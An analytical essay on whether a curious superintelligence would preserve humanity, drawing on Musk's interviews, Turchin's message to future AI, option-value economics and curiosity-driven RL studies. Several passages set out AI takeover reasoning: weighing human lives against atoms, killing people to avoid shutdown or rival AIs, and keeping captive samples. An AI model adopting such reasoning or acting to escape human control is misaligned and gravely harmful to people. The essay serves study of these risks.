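# Would a powerful agent preserve a system because it is worth studying?

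## The argument that AI would keep us because we are interesting

A superintelligent AI, a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, would have little need for human labor and might have other uses for the matter and energy that people and the biosphere take up. Writers on AI risk usually picture it as an optimizer, an agent that picks whichever available action best serves its goals, whatever they are. An optimizer with no concern for people would get rid of them as soon as something else served its goals better. One reply is that it would keep people and the biosphere because they are worth studying. On this view, they hold information the AI would want or need, and it would lose that information by destroying them.

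The argument is appealing partly because it only requires the machine to seek knowledge, not to be kind, and engineers have other reasons to build machines that seek knowledge. Elon Musk has used it to explain why systems built by his company xAI, which makes the Grok models, would be safe. The argument is also easier to check against experience than most claims about superintelligence. People have had power over apes, isolated peoples and the smallpox virus, and in each case some people had scientific reasons to keep what they could have destroyed.

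### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument has six premises.

1. The agent wants to learn, either for the sake of learning or because knowledge serves some other goal.
2. The system in question (humanity, say, or a rainforest) holds information that the agent does not yet have.
3. The agent cannot get that information as well or as cheaply from anything else.
4. Destroying the system would put the information out of reach for good.
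5. The agent expects to gain more from the information than from the best other use of what the system takes up.
6. The agent works this out before it acts, and then acts on it.

So the agent preserves the system.

Premise 5 compares a system's information value with its resource value. Information value is how much better an agent expects to achieve its own goals because of what it can learn from the system. Resource value is what the matter, energy, space or time the system takes up would be worth in its best other use. Humanity could be endlessly interesting and still have a higher resource value than information value, just as the owner of a library with more books than anyone could read might still prefer to build something else on the land.

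The other premises can fail too. An agent may stop wanting to learn early. A machine that makes paperclips has to know about steel and shipping, but once it has mastered those, further knowledge may be worth very little to it. It is safe to assume today that the system holds unknown information, since biologists could not write down all there is to know about a single species, but the assumption becomes less safe as the agent learns more. Destroying the system loses nothing if the agent has already copied what it wanted or can rebuild the system from what it kept. The agent also has to see the system's value in time. A machine that takes over in a hurry, under threat of being switched off, might destroy the system before recognizing its value.

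Most of the dispute concerns premise 3, that nothing could substitute for humans. An agent curious about minds could study other AIs, which would exist anyway. It could also design new creatures and experiment on them, or raise a few humans under conditions it chose, to test hypotheses that human history can't settle because it happened only once. The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the argument's best-known critics, doubt that ordinary living humans would be the best subject such an agent could find.

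### What "preserve" can mean

Even if all six premises hold, the conclusion is ambiguous, because an agent can keep what is interesting about a system in several forms. The original is the living or intact system itself, which for a species of frog is the wild population with its ponds and predators. A sample is a part of the original, or a few of its members, kept for study, such as a dozen frogs in a tank or some tissue in a freezer. A record is stored data about the original, such as a genome sequence, sound recordings or field notes. A model is a simulation that a biologist can run to answer questions that would otherwise require studying the frogs, such as how they would fare in warmer water.

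Samples, records and models each provide answers to some questions about the original but not others. The original's residual information value is what an agent can still learn from it after using all of them. Only this remaining value gives a curious agent a reason to keep the original, however fascinating the species is as a whole.

"Preserving humanity" can therefore mean any of four things:

- The information survives. The agent keeps records or models, and the people may all be dead.
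- Some members survive, as a sample, perhaps in captivity.
- The population survives, in numbers and surroundings that let it carry on, though the agent may confine it, steer it or experiment on it.
- The population lives freely and well.

Each outcome on this list requires more of the agent than the one above it, and curiosity alone best supports the first. To argue for freedom, a defender of the argument has to add that the agent wants to know how people live when nobody interferes with them. Some agents might want to know that, but others might want to know how people behave in a famine, and causing one would be the quickest way to find out. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, made the point with a 1967 short story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream," in which a supercomputer destroys humanity except for five people, whom it keeps to torture. The computer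 does preserve some members of humanity, and it may even find them interesting.

### Wanting to learn for its own sake

Terminal curiosity is wanting to learn for its own sake. An agent with terminal curiosity needs no other reason to study people, just as a birdwatcher needs no other reason to watch birds.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on curious machines since 1990. His programs invent their own goals and experiments, and they earn reward by creating and solving problems they could not solve before. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he expects later versions to overtake people and keep improving themselves up to the limits of computability and physics. Some of these AIs, he writes, will remain fascinated by life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it." He expects most of them to turn to space, which is hostile to humans but suits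 robots designed for it. Space is also far richer than the biosphere, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

Schmidhuber's argument gives people little reassurance, because only some AIs would be fascinated by life on Earth, and only until they understood it. That limit fits his formal theory, in which a learner is rewarded for progress in understanding. Still, if almost everything worth having lies elsewhere, most AIs have no pressing reason to fight over Earth, and a few interested ones might be enough to look after it. Schmidhuber does not draw that conclusion. He expects many kinds of AIs with partly conflicting goals to compete intensely, and he says it is OK that humans will have no significant role in spreading intelligence through the cosmos. In such a world, the fascinated minority could protect the biosphere only if the others had no use for it or the minority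 were strong enough to hold them off.

Musk has repeatedly argued that a powerful AI would keep humanity because we are interesting, starting with the launch of xAI in July 2023. Shin reported that Musk said at the launch that the safest AI to build was a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" one, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." He thought humanity was probably more interesting than the rest of the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined.

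Musk explained his reasoning at more length in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison on Collison's show, Cheeky Pint. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk derives several other goals from it. He argues that an agent must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to last, grow and take many forms. If it is curious about everything, it will also be curious about where humanity is going, which it can watch only if humanity continues. Musk wants people to settle Mars, but he called it "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks.

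An archive of humanity up to the day of its destruction would not show what humanity would have done next, so no record could replace humanity for an agent that wanted to learn this. A model might replace it if the model could predict human history well enough, so this reason to preserve humanity depends on how good the agent's models are.

Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks, but they are not as interesting as what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered by distinguishing scale from scope. Eliminating humanity, he said, would give the AI a minuscule number of extra robots or solar cells, each identical to the ones it had, and it would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how humanity evolves. This is the best version of the argument from terminal curiosity, because it requires only that humans add more to what there is to know than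 those extra robots would, not that they be the most interesting thing in the universe.

The argument is weak because it assumes that the robots would all be alike. Patel allowed that an AI might leave humans on Earth, but pointed out that it could also build a million different varieties of robot. An agent that valued variety would presumably do so. Humans would then compete with the most informative new thing the AI could make with the same resources, and Musk did not argue that humans would be more informative.

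Musk said these were probabilities. He did not promise that an AI would adhere to its mission, but he said one that did would want to see how humanity develops. He does not expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. When Patel asked whether the protected zones people have set aside for chimpanzees were the best humans could hope for, Musk replied that Grok would care about expanding human civilization. He added that he would make a point of telling it to, which means he is not relying on curiosity alone.

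Musk returned to the subject in October 2026 on *The Builders*, a podcast series by his biographer Walter Isaacson. Allen (2026), *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, is an English preview of the episode that emphasizes government spending; the passage on curiosity appears in Chinese accounts. *马斯克最新访谈* (October 2026), an edited translation on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports Musk as saying that an agent with a strong urge to explore would naturally regard human civilization as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a human society spread over several planets would offer it far more to study than a dead universe. A shorter report, 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), reports him as saying only that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity continue. "Would naturally" is a much stronger claim than "might", but both are translators' wordings, so we can't tell from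 them which Musk meant.

In 虎嗅网's version, the interviewer asks whether keeping civilization rich in information is a survival strategy. Musk agrees that one could infer this, and compares the world to a simulation in which the dull runs are shut down first. On that reasoning, people are safe as long as they stay interesting. A stagnant society would have less protection than an inventive one, and a small, well-documented people would have less than a large, unpredictable one.

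Six weeks later, on a podcast from Tablet magazine, Musk gave a different reason for keeping people. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) that he described humans as a safety net for civilization, because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. On this argument, people are worth keeping as a backup even if there is nothing left to learn from them, but they would lose that value as machines built up a record of reliability. In a translation of the same conversation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (December 2026), Musk also proposes that developers could give AI the goal of maximizing the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI with that goal would protect a free population directly, whether or not it found people interesting.

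### Wanting to learn for the sake of something else

Instrumental curiosity is wanting to learn because knowledge serves some other goal. Arguments based on it apply even to agents that have no human values and do not care about knowledge for its own sake.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many gold atoms as it can. To make gold for billions of years, it has to hold its territory that long, and the worst danger may come from alien civilizations or from the machines that replaced them. The gold-maker has never met any, so it has to infer what they might be like from how intelligence comes about. The only case it knows in detail is its own, which includes the evolution of life, the history of human societies and the work of the engineers who built the first AIs. A careful gold-maker would therefore preserve its history, study its origins closely and run simulations of the past to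 see how else things could have gone. Some who hold this view think the subject would take billions of years to exhaust, and that the agent would keep a good part of the ecosystem along with the humans. They claim this for a broad range of possible superintelligences, though by no means for all.

This reasoning has force because it links information to survival, which an agent needs for almost any goal. But the agent may not need living people to get that information. It could learn from records, such as archives, and from models, such as historical simulations. Closely observing one generation of humans might supply all the data the models require, and a generation is a very short time for such an agent. Other AIs would also be evidence about aliens, and perhaps better evidence than humans if machines usually replace the intelligent species that built them.

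Imagining aliens also has diminishing returns. The more resources an agent spends on it, the fewer insights it gets per unit, and fewer still that it can act on. The whole program might use only a tiny share of an interstellar civilization's resources. A share that small could be plenty for every human alive, but the agent has no evident reason to spend it on them instead of on more simulations. Accurate simulations of history would also be unpleasant to live in, because most people in the past lived shorter and harder lives than people do now.

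Alexey Turchin wrote *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) for AIs to read, above all for what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He wanted to persuade it that exterminating people would be a mistake by its own standards. Many of his roughly forty arguments have nothing to do with information, and he discusses at length the chance that the AI is living in a test. His arguments about information start from the claim that each human being holds a lot of it that is unique, which an AI could store with few resources but could hardly ever reconstruct once it was gone. If the AI one day met alien AIs, it might trade what it knew about humans. Earth could also be one of the most unusual planets in the universe. Because no agent can tell in advance which facts its long-term survival will depend on, Turchin argues that the AI should keep all of them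 and therefore spare the planet.

Turchin acknowledges that an AI could follow this advice without sparing very much. It could store the information about humans in milligrams of matter or house a small group of them in a base of a few thousand tons, while preserving Earth would take the most resources. He thinks an AI in a rush to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm or shell of collectors around the Sun, would take the planet apart. He even tells an AI that has to kill humanity "for whatever reason" to do it reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. This would leave only a record of humanity, which the AI could use to bring people back if it ever found a use for them. He estimates that his message, or a more sophisticated one, has around a 1 percent chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

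The request for reversible killing rests on an argument that is harder to dismiss than the rest, because it doesn't require anyone to say what humans would be useful for. Turchin points out that an agent that spares humanity can still destroy it later, whereas destroying it rules out every plan that involves humans. An agent that is about to turn whole planets into computers should also expect to know much more afterwards, and it may learn of a reason to want humans. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of delaying an irreversible act when waiting will bring information. An agent might hope to resurrect the species later, but before relying on that it would have to be sure that it could, and that killing and resurrecting people would take fewer resources than leaving them alone.

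This consideration matters most to an agent that knows little, so it applies to the hasty young machine that worries Turchin, if that machine considers it at all. It matters less as the agent learns, and an agent that thoroughly understands its options will keep humans only if it has found a definite use for them. If frozen brains and full records are enough to rebuild humanity, the agent can also preserve the option by storing those and then clear the planet. Even an agent that cannot rebuild anything loses something by waiting, since in the meantime it goes without whatever it would have made of Earth. How long it should wait depends on how much it loses compared with what it still expects to learn.

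## When information is worth more than the resources

An agent that could either keep a rainforest or use it up has to compare what it would learn from the forest with what it could make from the land, the timber and the sunlight. In the 1960s and 1970s, decision theorists and economists worked out how to measure both on one scale. They had contract bids and wild land in mind, but their methods apply to any agent that chooses actions by their expected results.

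### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the theory in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). The value of information depends on consequences as well as probabilities, but Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a message carries depends only on how probable the message was. Howard complained that, by Shannon's measure, a person learns as much from an odd choice of supper as from going bankrupt, if both were equally unlikely.

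Howard imagined a clairvoyant who truthfully answers one question before a decision. The answer is worth the decision maker's expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it. No experiment can reveal more about a question than its true answer, so this difference is the most that any experiment on that question can be worth.

His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives it an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost first would add only 1/96. Learning the rival bid would add 27/96, because the company could then bid just below its rival whenever it expected to make a profit. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible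 costs, but learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can do more with that information.

An agent with instrumental curiosity values information about humans only if that information could change what the agent does. A machine built to make gold, for example, would value knowledge of Etruscan grammar only if it could use that knowledge to make gold. An agent with terminal curiosity values learning for its own sake, but it still has to weigh learning against whatever else it could have.

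Howard also calculated that learning both facts would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. So the value of one answer depends on what else the agent knows. Learning about other things may leave an agent with less use for humans, but it can also leave it with more. For example, a biologist who can sequence genomes has more use for an unfamiliar frog than one who can't.

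An agent's attitude to risk affects how the value of information should be measured. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in expected utility that information brings from the most an agent should pay for it, and advises against using the first to compare information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter. The two measures agree for an agent that is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result, and the arithmetic that follows assumes such an agent.

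### What waiting is worth

Howard's clairvoyant gives answers before anyone has acted. Answers often come later, and an agent that has done something irreversible by then can no longer use them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for wild land that a planner could develop, as did the French economist Claude Henry in the same year. They found that waiting has an extra value, called quasi-option value.

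Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define the term exactly for a choice over two periods. Suppose two planners both leave the land alone in the first period. The uninformed planner expects to learn nothing new and will do whatever looks better on average in the second period. The informed planner will learn what the land is worth before making the second choice. The quasi-option value is how much better the informed planner expects to do. It is never negative, because the informed planner can always do what the uninformed one would do.

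A planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average leaves this amount out, and so undervalues keeping the land. Including it doesn't always change the decision. Arrow and Fisher pointed out that an irreversible act can still be right if its benefits are large enough to outweigh what it rules out.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the idea to a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of corn, discovered in the 1970s in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Breeders hoped to use it to develop a perennial corn. Fisher and Hanemann estimated what the option of leaving the land wild would have been worth a year before the discovery. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preservation would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that development would, up to $7 billion. On average, future development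 was worth $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion for future preservation. Even so, the option was worth $328 million. A planner should therefore have developed the land at once only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceeded those of preserving it by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would have developed it for any immediate gain.

Waiting has no such value if the agent cannot learn from it, as *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out. If the agent can learn only by using the system up, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 example is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to be commercially viable. How much the case is strengthened depends on how quickly the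 returns diminish. If the first well answers the question, the company need not drill a second. A surgeon who could learn anatomy only by dissection would be in a similar position, and so would an AI that had to take brains apart to understand them.

The two-period model also assumes that a planner who has developed the land has nothing left to learn that could matter. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) extends the model to three periods and to pollution control. There, the correction is the value of later information if the planner protects the ecosystem, minus its value if the planner doesn't. The subtraction matters for a powerful agent, which could keep learning after it had used up a planet. If it built telescopes and computers from the material, the value of what it discovered with them would be subtracted, and the correction could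 favor destroying the planet.

An agent might try to avoid choosing between preserving a system and using its resources by using only part of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, warns that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when development can be partial. Partial use may also cause irreversible damage. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of polluted lakes, where trout may never return after the pollution stops because a less desirable species has replaced them. An agent could similarly destroy a system by accident if it didn't know how much it could take before the damage became permanent.

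### The keep-or-use rule

An agent therefore has reason to keep the original only while the original's residual information value, including the value of waiting to learn more, exceeds its resource value plus the loss the agent expects from what the system might do to the agent.

Suppose an agent can use up a system now for a gain of 10, or one period later for a gain of 9. With probability p, the system will prove to be worth 100 as a source of knowledge, and otherwise it will have no value as one. The system poses no risk, and the agent has no record of it.

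Suppose a system has probability p of being worth 100 to the agent if kept and is otherwise worth nothing, while using up its resources now is worth 10. If the agent must decide for good before learning which case it is in, keeping the system is worth 100p on average, which is more than 10 only if p is above 10 percent. But if waiting one period reveals the answer, the agent can keep a valuable system and use up a worthless one for 9. Waiting is then worth 100p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 91p, on average. That is more than 10 whenever p is above 1/91, or about 1.1 percent, which is roughly a ninth of the earlier threshold.

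*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows how to break such a choice into parts. When p is 5 percent, using the system now is worth 10 and never using it is worth 5, a difference of 5 in favor of acting. An uninformed agent that waited would use the system in the second period, for 9, which is 4 more than never using it. Traeger calls this 4 the simple option value. The informed agent expects 13.55 from waiting, and the additional 4.55 is the quasi-option value. An agent should act now only if the difference of 5 exceeds the sum of the two option values. That sum is 8.55, so the agent should wait. When p is 0.5 percent, the quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.455, but waiting is worth only 9.455, so the agent should use the system now for 10.

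Waiting is also harder to justify when the answer takes longer to arrive. If the resources lose a tenth of their value each period and the answer takes ten periods, the probability needed to justify waiting rises from 1.1 to about 6.7 percent, even if the knowledge keeps its full value. The longer the wait, the closer that probability gets to the 10 percent the agent would need with no answer at all.

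If the agent also has a free record of the system that holds a share f of the 100, it keeps that share whatever it does with the original. Using up the system now is then worth 10 + 100fp, while waiting is still worth 9 + 91p, as long as the original remains worth keeping when it proves valuable. Waiting is therefore better only if p exceeds 1/(91 − 100f).

| Share of the knowledge in the record | Probability needed if the agent never learns | Probability needed if waiting reveals the answer |
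|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 90% or more | Keeping never pays | Keeping never pays |

With half the knowledge on record, the threshold is 1/41, so even a small chance that the system is valuable justifies keeping the original. The threshold rises quickly as more is recorded. Once the record holds 90 percent, studying the original can add at most another 10, and the agent can get 10 from the resources now, so it gains nothing by keeping the original even if it is certain that the system is valuable.

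That result assumes that the agent knows how good its record is. Suppose instead that there is a 90 percent chance that the record holds everything and a 10 percent chance that it is useless, and that waiting will show which. On average the record still holds 90 percent of the knowledge, but waiting is now worthwhile if p is above about 11 percent, because the agent can keep the original if the record turns out to be useless. An agent that doubts its record therefore has a reason to keep the original until it has checked the record against it. For most systems, no one has checked how good the records and models are.

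Risk can outweigh all of this. Suppose the agent's whole future is worth a million on the same scale, and the system has a one in ten thousand chance of ruining it during the wait. The expected loss is 100, which is more than any knowledge the system could hold would be worth in the example. A frog poses no such threat, but people might, at least to an AI that they could still switch off. Turchin guesses that to a young AI, being switched off would be a billion times worse than going without the atoms in human bodies. He argues that the AI should still not kill people, because an attempt at mass killing would only make them resist harder, and because the AI could protect itself by building infrastructure that human weapons cannot damage.

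*But why would the AI kill us?* argues the opposite: people who survived could try to build a competing superintelligence, and taking them apart sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt. On this view, an agent that kept people would also need resources to guard them. But a few thousand people on a sealed station would be far easier to guard than billions on Earth, so the risk is also a reason to keep a sample rather than everyone.

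### How large a sample

Statisticians have a standard way to decide how many subjects are enough. Suppose that an agent loses A/n through its remaining ignorance when it has n subjects, so that doubling the number of subjects halves the loss. This happens, for instance, when the agent is estimating an average and its loss grows with the square of its error. Each subject costs c to keep. The total cost is A/n + cn. One more subject saves about A/n², so the agent should go on adding subjects until that saving has fallen to c. The best number is

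n = √(A/c).

If A/c is 10¹², the agent should keep a million people. If the stakes are a hundred times higher, it should keep only ten times as many. Keeping all 8.2 billion people would require A/c to be 8.2 billion squared, or nearly 7 × 10¹⁹. With A/c at 10¹², the last of the 8.2 billion people would save the agent about one 67-millionth of the resources needed to keep that person.

The square root also appears in clinical trial design. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) asked how many patients a trial should include to do the most good for everyone with the disease. A larger trial makes later patients more likely to get the better treatment, but patients in the trial may get the worse one. Stallard and colleagues proved that as the number of people with the disease grows, the best trial size grows only in proportion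 to its square root. In one example, 100 people have the disease, the old treatment works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 100 percent. The best trial gives the new treatment to nine people.

Sometimes the best number of subjects to study is zero. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* describes a case with realistic costs in which a trial is worth running only if at least about 3,000 people stand to benefit. For smaller populations, doctors do better to rely on what they already believe. Likewise, an agent that was already fairly sure how humans worked, and had little to gain or lose from the details, might keep no humans to study.

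The numbers for humans are illustrative. Nobody knows what A would be for a superintelligence, and the loss may not fall as 1/n. The formula also treats people as interchangeable, like patients in a trial. If they aren't, the agent should keep more of them. Suppose humanity consists of 10,000 groups so different that the agent learns nothing about the others by studying one, and the stakes are spread equally among them. The agent then needs a separate sample from each group. With A/c at a trillion, it should keep 10,000 people from each, or 100 million in all, which is a hundred times the original figure.

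In the extreme case, each person is a separate subject of study, as Turchin's claim that every human being holds a lot of unique information suggests. Returns then don't diminish as the agent studies more people, and it should preserve anyone whose unique information is worth more than the resources needed to preserve that person. This would protect a very large population if the information were valuable enough. But much of what is unique to a person, such as memories, is the sort of information Turchin himself suggests storing as a scan.

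The formula also fails if the agent wants to study society as a whole. A million people chosen at random would not reproduce the world economy on a smaller scale, and an agent that wanted to see how eight billion people govern themselves would need all of them. In this case, information value does support keeping the whole population in its usual surroundings. But Earth would be a single case, and it is hard to draw general conclusions from one case. An agent interested in societies in general might prefer to compare a hundred small ones, each with only as many people as it takes to show the behavior being studied.

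### What keeping people would cost

The number worth keeping also depends on c, which could be very low for a superintelligence. Turchin puts the International Space Station at 300 tons for six people and assumes that an AI could build more efficiently, using 10 tons per person. A habitat for all of humanity would then weigh around 100 billion tons. He estimates that the easily available solid matter of the inner Solar System weighs 1.2 × 10²² tons, twice the mass of the Earth. The habitat would use less than one part in a hundred billion of that matter.

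If keeping each person takes 10 tons of matter, combining this figure with the square-root formula implies that A must be worth nearly 7 × 10²⁰ tons, about a ninth of the Earth's mass, for the agent to keep everyone. Having only one human to study would have to be as bad for the agent as losing that much matter. That is an enormous value to put on human data, but it might seem small to an agent that plans to use the resources of a galaxy.

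But the habitat protects only people, not the world they live in, so an AI that wanted to watch human societies in their natural setting couldn't use it to save resources. Turchin ranks keeping the Earth as the option that takes the most resources and a digital record as the one that takes the least. By his figures, the Earth is half of the easily available matter in the inner Solar System, though he notes that its gravity makes material hard to lift into space, so an AI might do better to mine the asteroids first.

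Preserving the Earth looks like a much smaller sacrifice to an agent that plans further ahead. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and so lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. Preserving the Earth would take more but probably still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) perhaps a trillionth. AIs that left the biosphere alone would also give up less than a billionth of the Sun's light, by Schmidhuber's figure in Scientific American.

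The argument is much stronger when the resources are worth this little. Suppose that in the earlier example they are worth 0.1 instead of 10, and 0.09 after a period. If waiting reveals the answer, the agent should wait if p exceeds about 0.01 percent. Keeping the original could also be worthwhile unless a record held at least 99.9 percent of the knowledge, up from 90 percent. An agent that could learn anything substantial from living people would then have a reason to keep them, even if it had excellent archives.

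But a low resource value doesn't show that the information value is higher. Turchin acknowledges that he is comparing two very small quantities. He thinks it safe to say that humans are worth 1 percent of all the resources available to any future AI, but he doesn't calculate this figure, although he does calculate the mass of the habitat. He also expects both quantities to shrink as the AI spreads through space, and his argument works only if people's usefulness stays above the value of their atoms throughout. That is doubtful for information in particular, because an agent can finish learning from a system while the system's matter is still useful for something else.

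Samples and records would take even fewer resources. Turchin's space base for a small group would take tens of millions of times less matter than the habitat for everyone. If the base answered the agent's questions as well as the habitat, an optimizer would choose the base, however little it saved. The argument's defenders and critics mainly dispute what else the agent could do with the savings and whether that would be worth the trouble. A comment thread on Redwood Research's estimates, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, discusses a related worry. An agent that cares only about the final arrangement of matter has no reason to favor people because they are already here, and would replace them with whatever it ranked higher even if sparing them took very few resources. One reply is that human motives don't work like that,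 since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. An agent could have this kind of respect for those who already exist, but it wouldn't come from curiosity alone.

The risk that people might build a rival superintelligence is no smaller because preserving them takes little matter. An agent that could gain a galaxy has more to lose to such a rival than one that could gain only a planet, so the same small chance of a rival matters more to it, at least until it is too well established for people to threaten.

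Redwood Research lists several further reasons why an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might fail to do so, and puts the chance that they would prevent it from acting on that wish at around 20 percent. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay would matter a great deal to it. In the worked example, if one period's delay halved the value of both the resources and the knowledge, waiting would need a probability of about 11 percent instead of 1.1 percent. Several AIs might be racing for territory, and any that slowed down for people's sake could lose a large part of its share. An AI might also never get around to keeping people alive, just as people and organizations seldom attend to very small priorities unrelated to their other work. Curiosity is less vulnerable to this last problem than slight kindness, because an AI that was actively studying people would already be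 attending to them, though only until the study ended.

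## What machines built to be curious do

People applying the keep-or-use rule to a future superintelligence have to guess how much it would value learning, but researchers have already built programs whose curiosity is defined by a formula. The formula gives the program a reward, a number it learns to maximize, for making certain kinds of observations. Anyone who knows the formula can work out what the program will seek and when it will stop seeking it.

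### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed the theory furthest. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to store it. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible. For example, a program that knows the law of gravity doesn't need to store a falling apple's position in every frame of a film, because it can calculate most of them. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves by learning:

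reward = bits needed to store the past before learning − bits needed to store the same past after learning

Suppose the agent checks a lamp 1,000 times, recording a one when it is on and a zero when it is off. If the lamp is always on, the agent can store the readings as "1,000 ones", which takes about 10 bits, and it can't compress them further. If the lamp flickers at random, the agent needs about 1,000 bits however long it studies the readings. If the lamp keeps repeating a sequence of 20 readings, the agent needs 1,000 bits until it notices the pattern. It can then store the sequence in 20 bits and the instruction to repeat it in, say, 30.

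| What the lamp does | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Flickers at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Repeats a sequence the agent hasn't noticed | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Repeats a sequence the agent knows | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Schmidhuber's agent earns a reward only while it is learning. It finds a dark room and a screen of white noise equally boring because it can't improve its description of either. It also loses interest in any system with a limited number of regularities once it has learned them. The agent can earn only 950 bits of reward in total from the repeating lamp, however long it watches.

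This weakens Turchin's argument that each human being holds unique information. Schmidhuber describes a program that has seen many faces, stores a typical one, and records each new face as its deviations from the typical one. If the deviations follow no pattern, they are like the random flicker, and the agent gains nothing by collecting more of them. The agent gets a reward from a person's uniqueness only if it helps the agent find a regularity.

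An agent can also mistake a regularity for noise. The digits of pi look random to a simple statistical learner, although a very short program can compute them. So an agent might be bored by people because it understood them completely, or because it had tried to understand them and failed.

### Rewards for surprise

Schmidhuber's first curious programs, in 1990, used a simpler formula that rewarded them for wrong predictions. He assumed that a program that predicts something badly still has something to learn about it. This assumption fails for the randomly flickering lamp. The program will guess wrong half the time forever, so it gets more reward from the random lamp than from any lamp it can learn to predict. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

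Prediction error is easy to compute, however, and researchers kept using it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, without telling the agents the score. One version still scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. The agents avoided dying, but only because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

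In the game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the agent got more reward from a half-destroyed wall than from an intact one because the remaining bricks formed a more complicated pattern. This shows that an agent can make a system more interesting by damaging it. It doesn't show that curious agents are destructive in general, since the aim of Breakout is to destroy the wall.

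Burda and colleagues also tested the "noisy TV" problem, until then a thought experiment. They put a TV in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent a remote control that switched the television to a random channel. The agent earned a reward for reaching the farthest room as well as for its prediction errors. With the television there, it learned to reach that room much more slowly, though in long runs it sometimes got there consistently. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the remote control mattered because a 2017 method had tried to ignore anything the agent couldn't affect, and the remote put the noise under the agent's control.

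A powerful agent with this kind of curiosity would have little reason to keep people. Human behavior is hard to predict, but random numbers are harder, and a machine can produce them with almost no resources.

### What agents do with what they have learned

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the noisy TV problem as still open. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested a new solution on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent had 35,000 steps to learn to predict the patterns.

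Bhaskara and Wang's reward is the agent's current prediction error minus the error expected to remain after it has learned all it can. A second, smaller network estimates the remaining error. In the random half, the two errors soon become almost equal, so the agent gets almost no reward there.

| Reward | Time in the learnable half, late in training | Final error there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | About 0% | 7.11 |
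| Improvement after one training step | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Bhaskara and Wang's method | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| The same method, told the true noise levels | 95.3% | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half. Rewarding improvement in prediction worked better, but still worse than moving at random, because improvement after a single step is a very noisy measure of learning. So an agent rewarded for learning can still misjudge where it is learning.

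Bhaskara and Wang's agent stayed in the learnable half because it hadn't finished learning it. Prediction error in that half can in principle fall to zero, and the reward would fall to zero with it, but the experiment ended before that happened.

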